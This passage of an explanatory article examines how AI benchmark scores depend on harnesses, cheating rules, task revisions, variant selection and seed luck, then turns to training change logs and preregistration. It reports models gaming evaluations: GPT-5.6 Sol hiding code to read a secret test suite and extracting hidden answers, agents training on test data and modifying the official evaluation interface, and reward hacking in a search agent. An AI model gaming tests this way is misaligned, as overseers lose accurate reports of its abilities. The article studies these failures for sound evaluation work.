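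ARC Prize argues that each harness measures something different. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends the second approach because it matches how people use its models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending it, since the features belong to its own programming interface, but its argument also has merit. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that discards the reasoning may handicap them more than a model trained differently, even though both use the same interface.

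TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison, which TNW had also printed, was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. This comparison was wrong because Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, about 55 points apart. The other 37 points in the shared comparison came from testing Astra with a different harness and effort setting.

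ARC Prize had labelled both results and has promised to keep reporting both. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses in the notes on the data. But the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% and does not name the harness, so readers who took the number from there had no reason to look for another.

Differences like this predate AI agents. In 2023, Hugging Face found that the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored about 64% on MMLU with two implementations of the test and 49% with a third. Marin's trouble with calculator notes on GSM8K was similar.

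### How should a tester score cheating?

METR, a research organization in Berkeley, measures how well AI agents can carry out long tasks, mainly in software. It estimates each task's length from the time a skilled person needs, then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance is one half, so METR calls $h$ the model's 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of tasks the model can manage, not how long the model can run.

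In June 2026, METR (2026) published three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

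| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR estimated in January that the horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take more than a year.

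None of the rules is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures a different ability, that of finding flaws in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about Sol's limit, which is why the interval became so wide. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

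The result also depends on who decides what counts as cheating. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives its current estimates, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, its staff look for others, and several people review the flagged attempts before deciding the scores. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. Changing the instructions can therefore change the horizon by affecting both the number of attempts that succeed and the number that reviewers throw out.

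### A mistake in the curve

In March 2026, METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, without running any new tests, because it had found a mistake in the code that fitted the curves. The code was supposed to choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that made the observed successes and failures most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$, which made every curve slightly too flat.

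METR (2026) explained in a post on its modelling assumptions that the penalty's effect depended on the strength of the model. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so most of the evidence about a strong model comes from tasks shorter than its horizon. The penalty flattened the curve fitted to those results, so the curve fell to 50% at a longer task length, which raised the estimated horizon. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the estimate. The mistake therefore widened the measured gap between old and new models.

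METR showed how sensitive the curve is using Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it had measured by then. The model occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those failures to successes in the data, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

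Other reasonable choices would have moved the estimate further than the correction did. Fitting alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's own interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

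A 20% correction is small next to an interval that wide, and it hardly changed what anyone could say about one model. But the interval mainly reflects the chance that METR would have got a different result with other tasks. The mistake could still have distorted the trend, because it shifted the results for all the strongest models in the same direction.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, later reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The trend appears fairly sturdy, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.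 The doubling time might also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

METR handled the correction well, though the details are in two places. The March 3 entry in the update log on its estimates page mentions the mistake but not its size. The post, published 17 days later, gives the formula with and without the penalty and charts both sets of estimates for every model. Both sets are labeled Time Horizon 1.1, so anyone quoting a result for a recent model under that label also needs to give the date.

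### Replacing the questions

METR had introduced that version in January, when it changed both the tasks and the software that runs them at once. The old set had 170 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR (2026) published the old and new horizons side by side.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
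|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR re-evaluated the models, the older ones scored lower and the newer ones scored higher, although the models themselves had not changed. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to new tasks that probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. It also warns that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

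To measure the new software's effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR then ran three models on the new tasks with both systems and got nearly the same results. For o3, they were 116 and 119 minutes. METR concluded that most of the change came from the tasks and from chance. Marin would have had to repeat its cooldown several times to separate its changes in this way, which takes far more computing than retesting a finished model.

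Evaluators can retest an older model only while it is still available. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It skipped some because they were too far behind to affect the trend, and others because they were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the evaluation software. It tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks, using the old software, just before OpenAI withdrew them. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 it kept the old results, so its longest trend line combines measurements from two different task sets.

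METR has since changed its tasks again, because the best models were solving too many of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations, which METR published in November. The new tasks include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Human judgment can shift over time, unlike an automatic check, so later comparisons will also depend on who did the scoring.

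Corrections to faulty questions cause the same problem. Epoch AI, a research organization, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose top level is Tier 4. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all levels. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 refers to the second version, which OpenAI specified in the announcement's chart title but not in its opening paragraph.

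A percentage score on the old set isn't enough to calculate the score on the new one. Suppose a tester removes 7 of 50 problems and leaves the others unchanged. A model that had solved 25 of the original 50, or 50%, would now score 42% (18 of 43) if it had solved all 7 of the removed problems, and 58% (25 of 43) if it had solved none of them. Anyone with the result for each problem can recalculate the score exactly, but the percentage alone leaves a range of 16 points. Corrections to the answer key widen the range, because a correct answer that the old key marked wrong now earns credit.

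SWE-bench asks models to fix real bugs in software projects. In 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's developers released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that programmers had checked for fairness. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33% of the new one. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It reported that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the 500. The rate of faulty tests is probably much lower among the other 362, since models usually solved them.

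The faulty tests make high scores hard to interpret. Some require details that the problem description never mentions, such as a particular function name. A model can pass these by luck or because the original fix was in its training data. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a higher score at the top of the ranking may partly reflect better memory. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. A developer that switches starts a new series of results, and a lower first score on the new benchmark is not evidence that its model has become worse.

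### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Developers can also raise a score by choosing which model to report. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had tested many private variants there and published results only for the ones they chose. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

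Picking the best of several results inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that each has the same true rating $\mu$, and that the luck of the votes adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that one variant's measured rating stays below $\mu+z\sigma$ is $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best of $N$ stays below that level only if all of them do, which has a probability of

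$$\Phi(z)^N.$$

With $N=27$, the chance that the best rating is less than one standard deviation above the truth is under 1%. The chance that it is more than two above is about 46%. On average, the best rating is

$$\mu+\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz\approx\mu+2.0\,\sigma,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Most of the inflation comes from the first few attempts. The best of 2 is already 0.56 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 10 is 1.54 too high.

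The gain in rating points depends on $\sigma$. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Two draws from the same normal distribution differ by about $1.13\sigma$ on average, so this single pair gives a very rough estimate of 15 points for $\sigma$ and about 30 points for the gain from the best of 27.

The researchers' own simulation produced a larger gain, roughly 100 points from testing 10 variants. Luck in the voting could hardly explain that much, because for 1.54 standard deviations to equal 100 points, $\sigma$ would have to be about 65 points. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences in quality between the variants. The leaderboard's operators made a similar point in their objection. They argued that a company that finds its best model by testing has found a better model, much as a basketball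 league's best shooter really is better than the average player. They also replied that any company may submit more variants, so those that submit fewer are not treated unfairly.

The two positions are compatible if one divides the gain. Let $\sigma_e$ be the spread due to luck and $\sigma_a$ the spread in true quality. The share of the winner's lead that comes from luck is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

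Suppose, for illustration, that $\sigma_e$ is 15 points and $\sigma_a$ is 20. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of 25, and the best of 27 variants scores about 50 points above the average. About 32 of those points are real, and the other 18 are luck. A fresh set of votes on the winner would remove the 18, if the operators didn't carry over the votes from private testing. The operators' argument therefore holds for the larger part of the gain in this example, but it doesn't justify reporting the original rating, and it doesn't help a small laboratory that can afford to build only two variants.

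A leaderboard rating describes what users get only if the developer releases the variant that earned it. When Meta announced Llama 4, it cited the rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation but released different weights. The released version ranked far lower when it appeared on the leaderboard. Retesting the experimental version would not have corrected the error, because the rating belonged to a different model from the one released.

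### The luck of a single run

The same arithmetic applies to mathematics tests, where scores vary by chance with the random seed. The seed determines the random part of a model's choice of each token. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran small reasoning models with different seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on short tests.

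Variation on that scale is unsurprising. AIME 2024, a popular competition test, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has an even chance on every problem, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points. It is smaller if the model reliably solves some problems and reliably fails others. At 9 points, a team that ran ten seeds and reported the best would exaggerate its score by about 14 points, more than many papers claim for a new training method. If it averaged 16 runs instead, the standard deviation would fall to a quarter of its size, around 2.3 points. Averaging does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 problems, since another 30 might suit the model better or worse.

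### What a score's record should contain

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if each score were published with more detail about the evaluation. Astra's score needs the set of games, the harness and the reasoning effort. Sol's needs details including how METR treated cheating. A FrontierMath score needs a version number, and an Arena rating needs the number of variants the company tried. Results for each question are especially useful because they let others recalculate a score after a correction, as ErnestScribbler could rework METR's trend from published data.

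Two recent projects try to standardize such records. STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how model reports describe tests of dangerous biological and chemical capabilities. It sets out what a reader needs to judge a result, including how the developer ran the test and obtained the score. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition of researchers, defines a common file format for results from different harnesses, with fields for the model, the settings and the source of the score, so that software can compare the results.

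A common format makes it easier to see that two scores came from different harnesses. It can't supply missing results, such as a Provider Adapter score for Sol on the games ARC Prize used for Astra. It also doesn't reveal selective reporting by itself. A developer could file a complete record for the best of 27 variants and no record for the other 26, unless it had registered beforehand how many it would test.

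## What should a log of training changes contain?

A training log should let someone who wasn't present for the run pick any checkpoint and find out which data, code, reward and tests produced it, who changed what along the way, and why. Laboratories' experiment trackers already store settings and measurements automatically, and their version control stores every state of the code. But *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that such tools often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and for what reasons.

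### The fields

An entry has to identify the weights by giving the name of the run, the step at which the change took effect, and the checkpoint from which training continued. It should also list what the team loaded besides the weights. Two of Marin's restarts began from the same checkpoint, so the step number alone would not tell them apart.

Each entry should record the old and new values of whatever changed. Software should read both from the running program, because a plan or configuration file shows only what somebody intended. What actually ran may differ, as with Marin's update filter.

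A data manifest lists the files in use, each file's share of the mixture, and a hash of its contents. File names alone are not enough. Comparing hashes would have revealed the outdated dataset on Marin's cluster, because its hash would have differed from the corrected version's. For software, the equivalent of the hash is the code commit, which version control assigns to one exact state of the code. The entry should also note any uncommitted edits.

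For reinforcement learning, the log should record version numbers for both the reward and the parser, the code that extracts the answer from a model's output for scoring. Suppose a model ends its solution with "12 boxes, or 144 eggs". A parser that takes the first number finds 12, and one that takes the last finds 144. Switching between them changes the reward even though the scoring rule stays the same. If a grader assigns the score, the entry should also include the grader's exact version and prompt. The version of the evaluation harness should cover any step that converts checkpoints for testing, because the Apertus team lost a setting during such a step.

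Other log fields cover decisions. Ojewale and colleagues treat each decision as a separate event, with a responsible person, a rationale, any conditions, and links to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. They distinguish approvals from waivers, which permit a limited exception to a normal control, and from attestations, in which somebody vouches for a fact such as a dataset's licence.

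The log should also include the result of the change and any abandoned branches, meaning training that the team discarded. Marin's doubtful token count for its discarded restarts suggests that developers easily lose track of these branches.

### A complete entry

For an invented example, take a team that is training a model to answer questions by searching the web. Its reward is

$$R=c+0.3g,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $g$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the answer cites the pages that the model found. At step 18,400 the team discovers that the model has learned to cite more and answer worse. It goes back to the checkpoint from step 15,000 and changes the reward so that citations count only when the answer is correct.

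| Field | Entry 212 |
|---|---|
| Time written | 12 March, 16:40 |
| Time of effect | 12 March, 17:05 |
| Run | search-07, new branch B |
| Step of the decision | 18,400 on branch A |
| Parent checkpoint | Step 15,000, with optimizer state |
| Old value | $R=c+0.3g$ |
| New value | $R=c\,(1+0.3g)$ |
| Reason | From step 15,000 to 18,000, average $g$ rose from 0.52 to 0.81 while correct answers fell from 61% to 55% |
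| Expected result | At least 61% correct at step 18,000 of branch B, otherwise stop and review |
| Requested by | Engineer on call (by name) |
| Approved by | Head of reinforcement learning (by name) |
| Data manifest | questions-14, hash 9c41…, unchanged |
| Code commit | 7be20d4, no uncommitted edits |
| Reward version | 3.2 before, 4.0 after |
| Parser version | 2.1, unchanged |
| Harness version | 5.3, with 1,000 held-out questions |
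| Abandoned branch | Branch A after step 15,000, all checkpoints kept |
| Result | To follow in a separate entry |
| Hash of entry 211 | 5f0a… |

Readers can also see from the numbers in the reason field why the team took so long to notice. If the average reward in training followed the same figures, it rose from $0.61+0.3\times0.52=0.766$ to $0.55+0.3\times0.81=0.793$, so a chart of the total would have shown steady progress. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this failure in a real search agent, whose accuracy fell while its scores for grounding its answers, limiting its costs and avoiding redundant searches improved. The training score looked healthy throughout. Verma's remedy was also to make the extra rewards depend on a correct answer.

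The team adds the result as a new entry, because filling it in later would alter an existing one. Entry 219 might record that branch B reached 63% correct at step 18,000, with the same harness and questions. The abandoned branch A is now a useful comparison, because it started from the same weights, also trained for 3,000 steps, and ended at 55%. With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions would rarely produce an eight-point gap by chance, though a second run with a different random seed would make the case stronger. If the team had deleted branch A and its scores, it could only have compared 63% with the starting score of 61%, and a two-point difference could easily be luck.

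### How a hash chain exposes editing

A team that regrets entry 212 might be tempted to change it. A hash chain makes this harder by including the hash of each entry in the next. If $e_n$ is the text of entry $n$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_n=H(e_n,\,h_{n-1}).$$

In a toy version, each entry $e_n$ is a single number, the weight of a reward in hundredths. Its hash $h_n$ is the remainder after dividing $10h_{n-1}+e_n$ by 97, where $h_{n-1}$ is the previous hash and $h_0=1$. Entries of 20, 30 and 25 then give hashes of 30, 39 and 27.

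Suppose somebody later changes the second entry from 30 to 20. Its hash should now be 29, but the log still contains 39, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the edit. If the editor replaces 39 with 29, the third hash should be 24, not 27. To hide the edit, the editor has to rewrite every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log. With only 97 possible hashes, the editor could instead look for a different false entry that also produces 39. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has $2^{256}$ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

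Ojewale and colleagues built this into a small open-source library. It writes one event per line, hashes each event together with the previous hash, and includes a verifier that recomputes the hashes and reports the position of the first mismatch. They write that this check confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, which is too strong a claim for a plain chain. The library starts from a fixed, public value and uses no secret, so anyone who can overwrite the file can also recompute all the hashes in seconds, and the altered log will pass the verifier. Somebody can also delete the last ten entries and leave a valid, shorter chain.

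Both tricks fail if an outsider holds a recent hash. In the toy log, an auditor who received the number 27 by email that day would know that a log ending in 24 is not the same log. The paper suggests external timestamping and digital signatures for stronger protection, and a laboratory needs something like these if it wants outsiders to rely on its log.

Hashes can't reveal an entry that was false when somebody wrote it, or a change that nobody entered, so proving that a log is true takes other evidence. In the example, the chain would protect the stated reason even if somebody had made it up.

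### Recording a change as it happens

Engineers are more likely to keep a log if the software writes most of it. The library from Ojewale and colleagues attaches to a standard training program with a few lines of code. It records an event when fine-tuning starts and ends, after each pass through the data, after each evaluation and at each saved checkpoint. A separate command prompts a person for the owner, reason and scope of a decision and adds them to the same file. The library does not automatically record a change of setting in the middle of a run, so a developer would have to add an event for that.

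The researchers showed on a small example that the parts work together. They did not test the library in an organization, and their two case studies, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing tool, are invented. They describe the extra work as modest but report no measurements of time or storage.

*Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that records changes to training as it makes them. The training code declares which settings others may change. A person, a script or a language model can then submit a request, which the software labels with an identifier and adds to a queue. The training loop applies the requests one at a time at points its developers have chosen as safe, such as between two steps, and writes the outcome of each to a journal. If a requested number is outside the permitted range, the software applies the nearest permitted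 value, so the log needs to include both the requested value and the one applied.

The developers tried the system on five small workflows, including sentiment classification and reinforcement learning on number puzzles. In one run, the language model in charge requested a checkpoint at 6:01:46, and two seconds later the journal recorded a saved checkpoint at step 200 with an evaluation loss of 0.2709. The trials are good evidence that the same mechanism can record many kinds of change but, as the developers caution, they do not show that changing settings during a run improves models. On the hardest number puzzles, for example, accuracy went from 3.2% to 23.2%, but the lower figure comes from one round without the language model and the higher from the best of seven later rounds. The journal keeps the unsuccessful rounds, so a reader can see how many attempts preceded the best score. The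 main drawback is delay, since training pauses while the language model selects its next action.

A team can still bypass the queue by stopping the run, editing the code and restarting. Many of the changes described so far happened this way, including Marin's move to QK-Norm. To record these changes, a log also needs an automatic comparison of the full configuration before and after every restart.

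### Logging every reward and every sample

A change log can show that reward version 4.0 replaced version 3.2, but someone has to look at the outputs each version scored to find out what the change did. Verma, whose book draws on training runs with one or a few GPUs, recommends writing one line for every attempt at a task. Each line records the run, step and sample; the model's full output and tool calls; the total reward and each of its components; warnings about cut-off or unreadable answers; and the reward and parser versions.

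If the log contains the full output, a developer can apply a new reward to old answers without running the model again. In the invented example, the team could have scored branch A's outputs with version 4.0 before restarting, to check that the new version ranked correct answers above well-cited wrong ones. Logging the reward's components shows which part a model is exploiting. Verma offers this as advice from experience and doesn't measure the overhead of logging, but warns that the volume is large. By default, Verma suggests logging everything during evaluation and, if there is too much, only a sample during training.

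Suppose that each training step uses 512 questions with 16 answers each, and that each answer with its reasoning takes up 40 kilobytes. The 8,192 answers would take up about 330 megabytes per step, or 3.3 terabytes over 10,000 steps. The scores, versions and warnings, at 200 bytes per answer, would add only about 16 gigabytes in total. A team could keep these short fields for every answer, and the full text for one answer in a hundred and for any answer with a warning. It could not re-score most old answers, but it could still count how often answers earned each component of the reward.

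*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) applies the same idea to training data. Its system, FG-Trac, records when training used each sample and in what role. It groups the records in a Merkle tree, which hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. It publishes only the root, on a blockchain, where the developer can't quietly replace it. To prove that one record belongs to a set of a million, the developer has to reveal only that record and about 20 hashes, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. In a plain chain, the auditor would have to replay all the entries.

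The researchers tested FG-Trac on a small image classifier with 60,000 pictures. Over 100 passes through the data, training took less than 2% longer, accuracy hardly changed (76.2% with FG-Trac and 76.4% without), and the records filled 1.2 gigabytes. On two medical datasets with fewer than 900 patients each, passes took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long, but this added less than a second to passes that otherwise took about half a second or less.

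None of the models was a language model, but the figures can be used to estimate roughly how much storage a language model's records would need. The image classifier's records take about 200 bytes per picture per pass. Marin's larger model trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 billion samples of 4,096 tokens. At 200 bytes per sample, a full record would take up around 310 gigabytes, less than half the size of the final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model. Storage is therefore no strong objection to recording which samples a model was trained on and when.

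FG-Trac also estimates how much each training sample $s_j$ influenced the model's output for another sample $s_i$, and this part is much more expensive. It adds up

$$I(s_j\to s_i)=\sum_{k}\nabla\ell(\theta_k,s_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_k,s_j)$$

over a few checkpoints $\theta_k$, where $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the loss on a sample rises fastest. The score is positive if training on $s_j$ would also have lowered the loss on $s_i$. Computing it for all the training data takes a new gradient for every sample at every chosen checkpoint, which is roughly the cost of one more pass through the data each time. For a language model that sees most of its data once, scoring at a single checkpoint could nearly double the computing bill. The published root also guarantees only that nobody has altered the score since. The score is still an estimate, whereas the time at which training used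 a sample is a fact.

Chen and colleagues assume that the operator runs the recording software as designed. If the operator switches it off before it publishes a root, there is nothing to check.

### Missing reasons and late entries

Automatic records leave out the reason for a change, and software for making changes may not have a field for it. The requests in *Interactive Training 2* include an action, its details, a source, an identifier and a time, but no reason. The language model's written plans partly make up for this, though a person who changes a setting by hand may leave no explanation. The library from Ojewale and colleagues can require a rationale for each decision, but a hurried engineer can still enter something as vague as "improves stability".

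Reward Reports, the living documents that Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, cover more, including what the designers expect of a reward. The proposal is a template, not software, so it depends mainly on people taking the time to write and update the reports. Its questions would work well as fields in a change log, which is why the entry for the invented search model includes an expected result. If branch B had reached only 58%, the team would have had to acknowledge that the change had failed by its own standard. Without a recorded expectation, the team could have pointed out that 58% was better than 55%.

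People also write entries late or reconstruct them from other records, as *Reversible Foundations* did. A late entry can be accurate, but its writer already knows the result and tends to give a reason that fits it. The log should therefore record when a change took effect and, separately, when somebody wrote the entry. A late entry should also list the files or messages it relies on.

A hash chain helps a little against backdating because it fixes the order of the entries. If an account of step 18,400 comes after an entry about step 30,000, somebody wrote it late, whatever its date. The chain doesn't verify the dates themselves, which come from the writer's own computer. A root or hash published elsewhere on Monday proves that the entries it covers existed by Monday, so a team that publishes one every day can't backdate an entry by more than a day.

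### Journals kept by AI agents

AI agents now train models, and some keep their own logs. On PostTrainBench, which tests this ability, an agent gets a small base model and ten hours on one GPU to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides tools and instructions for such agents. After each round of training, the agent appends an entry with its motivation, starting checkpoint, data, method, settings, evaluation protocol, result, analysis and next action. The entry covers most of the fields above but does not include an approver.

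The journal seems to help. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to train, the full system scored 32.6. Without its logging and planning tools, it scored 24.1, slightly below the 26.7 of an agent with only a command line. Failed evaluation commands rose from 7.6% to 19.6%, partly because the agent lost track of which model it was supposed to test. Since the researchers removed logging and planning together, the loss of the journal may not explain the whole drop in score.

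With the full system, the agent took 111 trained models to evaluation and kept 7 improvements. Without the logging and planning tools, it took 30 to evaluation and kept 2. The success rate was a little over 6% in both cases, which suggests that the tools mainly helped the agent complete more attempts rather than making each attempt more likely to succeed.

*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents act on what they have written down. Across 1,338 recorded attempts at PostTrainBench, agents switched to a different training algorithm, source of data or sequence of stages in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%). The researchers then gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an append-only journal, a library of advice, and a second agent to evaluate its models and make suggestions.

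The journal for one HumanEval attempt included the entry "SFT plateau confirmed" (supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping). The evaluator told the agent to abandon fine-tuning and recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 evaluations. The agent wrote a reinforcement learning script but never ran it, and trained 14 fine-tuned variants instead. Across one attempt on each of three benchmarks, the agent followed all 22 suggestions for adjusting its current approach and none of the 21 for switching to a different one.

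Removing the agent's journal lowered the average HumanEval score over three runs from 62.8% to 50.2%. The score on GSM8K fell by 2.8 points, which was less than the variation between runs. The agent used its notes to improve what it was already doing rather than to try something else.

The researchers also tested whether switching approaches would have helped, since staying with one isn't always a mistake. For one earlier attempt on each benchmark, they went back to a checkpoint partway through and told the agent to switch to a named alternative. It did better than in its original attempt every time, scoring 65.2% instead of 47.8% on GSM8K and 62.8% instead of 52.0% on HumanEval. On AIME 2025 it solved two of 30 problems instead of none, which could be chance. The researchers chose the moments and the alternatives after seeing how the attempts had gone, so these results show that a better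 approach existed, not that an agent should usually switch. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept using supervised fine-tuning on all three benchmarks.

A log kept by an agent is only as reliable as the agent. Lim and colleagues did preliminary runs with a newer model, Fable 5, and found cases in which the agent trained on test data or modified the official evaluation interface. In one run, the agent's own evaluation gave 13.3% on AIME 2025, while the official evaluation gave zero. The evaluator's software should therefore write the score and the harness version into the log, and the agent should not have permission to change either.

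To make agents act on their notes, Lim and colleagues suggest requiring them to choose explicitly after every evaluation whether to continue their current approach or switch. They have not tested this, and it may fail as the general request to reconsider did, because an agent could write a justification for continuing each time. A rule outside the agent's control might work better. Ojewale and colleagues describe profiles that require events to happen in a set order, such as an approval before any deployment. Once the journal records a plateau, a similar rule could block another run of the same kind until a person approves it.

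A required approval can become a formality because people also ignore records. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments. Some checks need no judgment, so a program can run them. It can compare the reward versions in the rollout log with those in approved entries and stop training if it finds one that nobody approved. It can also compare the data manifest with the list of planned datasets to catch omissions like the one in early versions of Claude Opus 4.

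## What can be registered before a run starts?

A change log records what a team did to a model, but it can't show which result the team would originally have called a success unless someone wrote that down before training began. Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades, and their answer, preregistration, has well-documented strengths and failures.

### How clinical trials do it

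Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial publicly before the first patient enrols. A fuller plan, the protocol, sets out who can take part, what treatment they get and how the researchers will analyse the results. Both the dated registration and the protocol name a primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeds, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks. Researchers can amend the plan later, but the registry keeps the earlier versions with their dates.

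Naming the outcome in advance matters because a trial measures many things. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and each of $k$ independent outcomes has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-0.95^k,$$

which is 40% for ten outcomes. Researchers who can choose the outcome afterwards will often have something to report.

Registration doesn't prevent undeclared changes to a plan unless someone compares the published article with the plan. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. The journals published only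 23 of the 58 letters.

Some discrepancies were not attempts to mislead. Editors at one of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that COMPare ignored amendments made after a trial had started. COMPare replied that a trial's article should declare such changes, and it did not count declared changes as errors. That seems right, since few readers will look up the trial's registry entry.

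### Which parts carry over to training?

Of the items registered for a clinical trial, the primary outcome is the easiest to adapt to a training run. It would be a score on a named benchmark, registered with the harness version, the checkpoint to be tested and the number of random seeds. The treatment corresponds to the training recipe, meaning the data mixture, learning-rate schedule and reward versions. A developer can also register a rule for when to stop the run.

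A control group is harder to provide, because a laboratory trains its largest model once and has no untreated copy for comparison. Its engineers also watch the loss every day, whereas the people running a trial normally don't see the results until the end. Small training experiments can be closer to a trial. *FREA* (2026), a chemistry benchmark paper, trained a model seven times from the same starting weights, with the same seed and for the same 6,250 steps. The runs differed only in the pairs of reactions used in one part of the training: one run used none, five used 800,000 pairs from a single method, with a different method for each run, and one used 160,000 pairs from each of the five methods.

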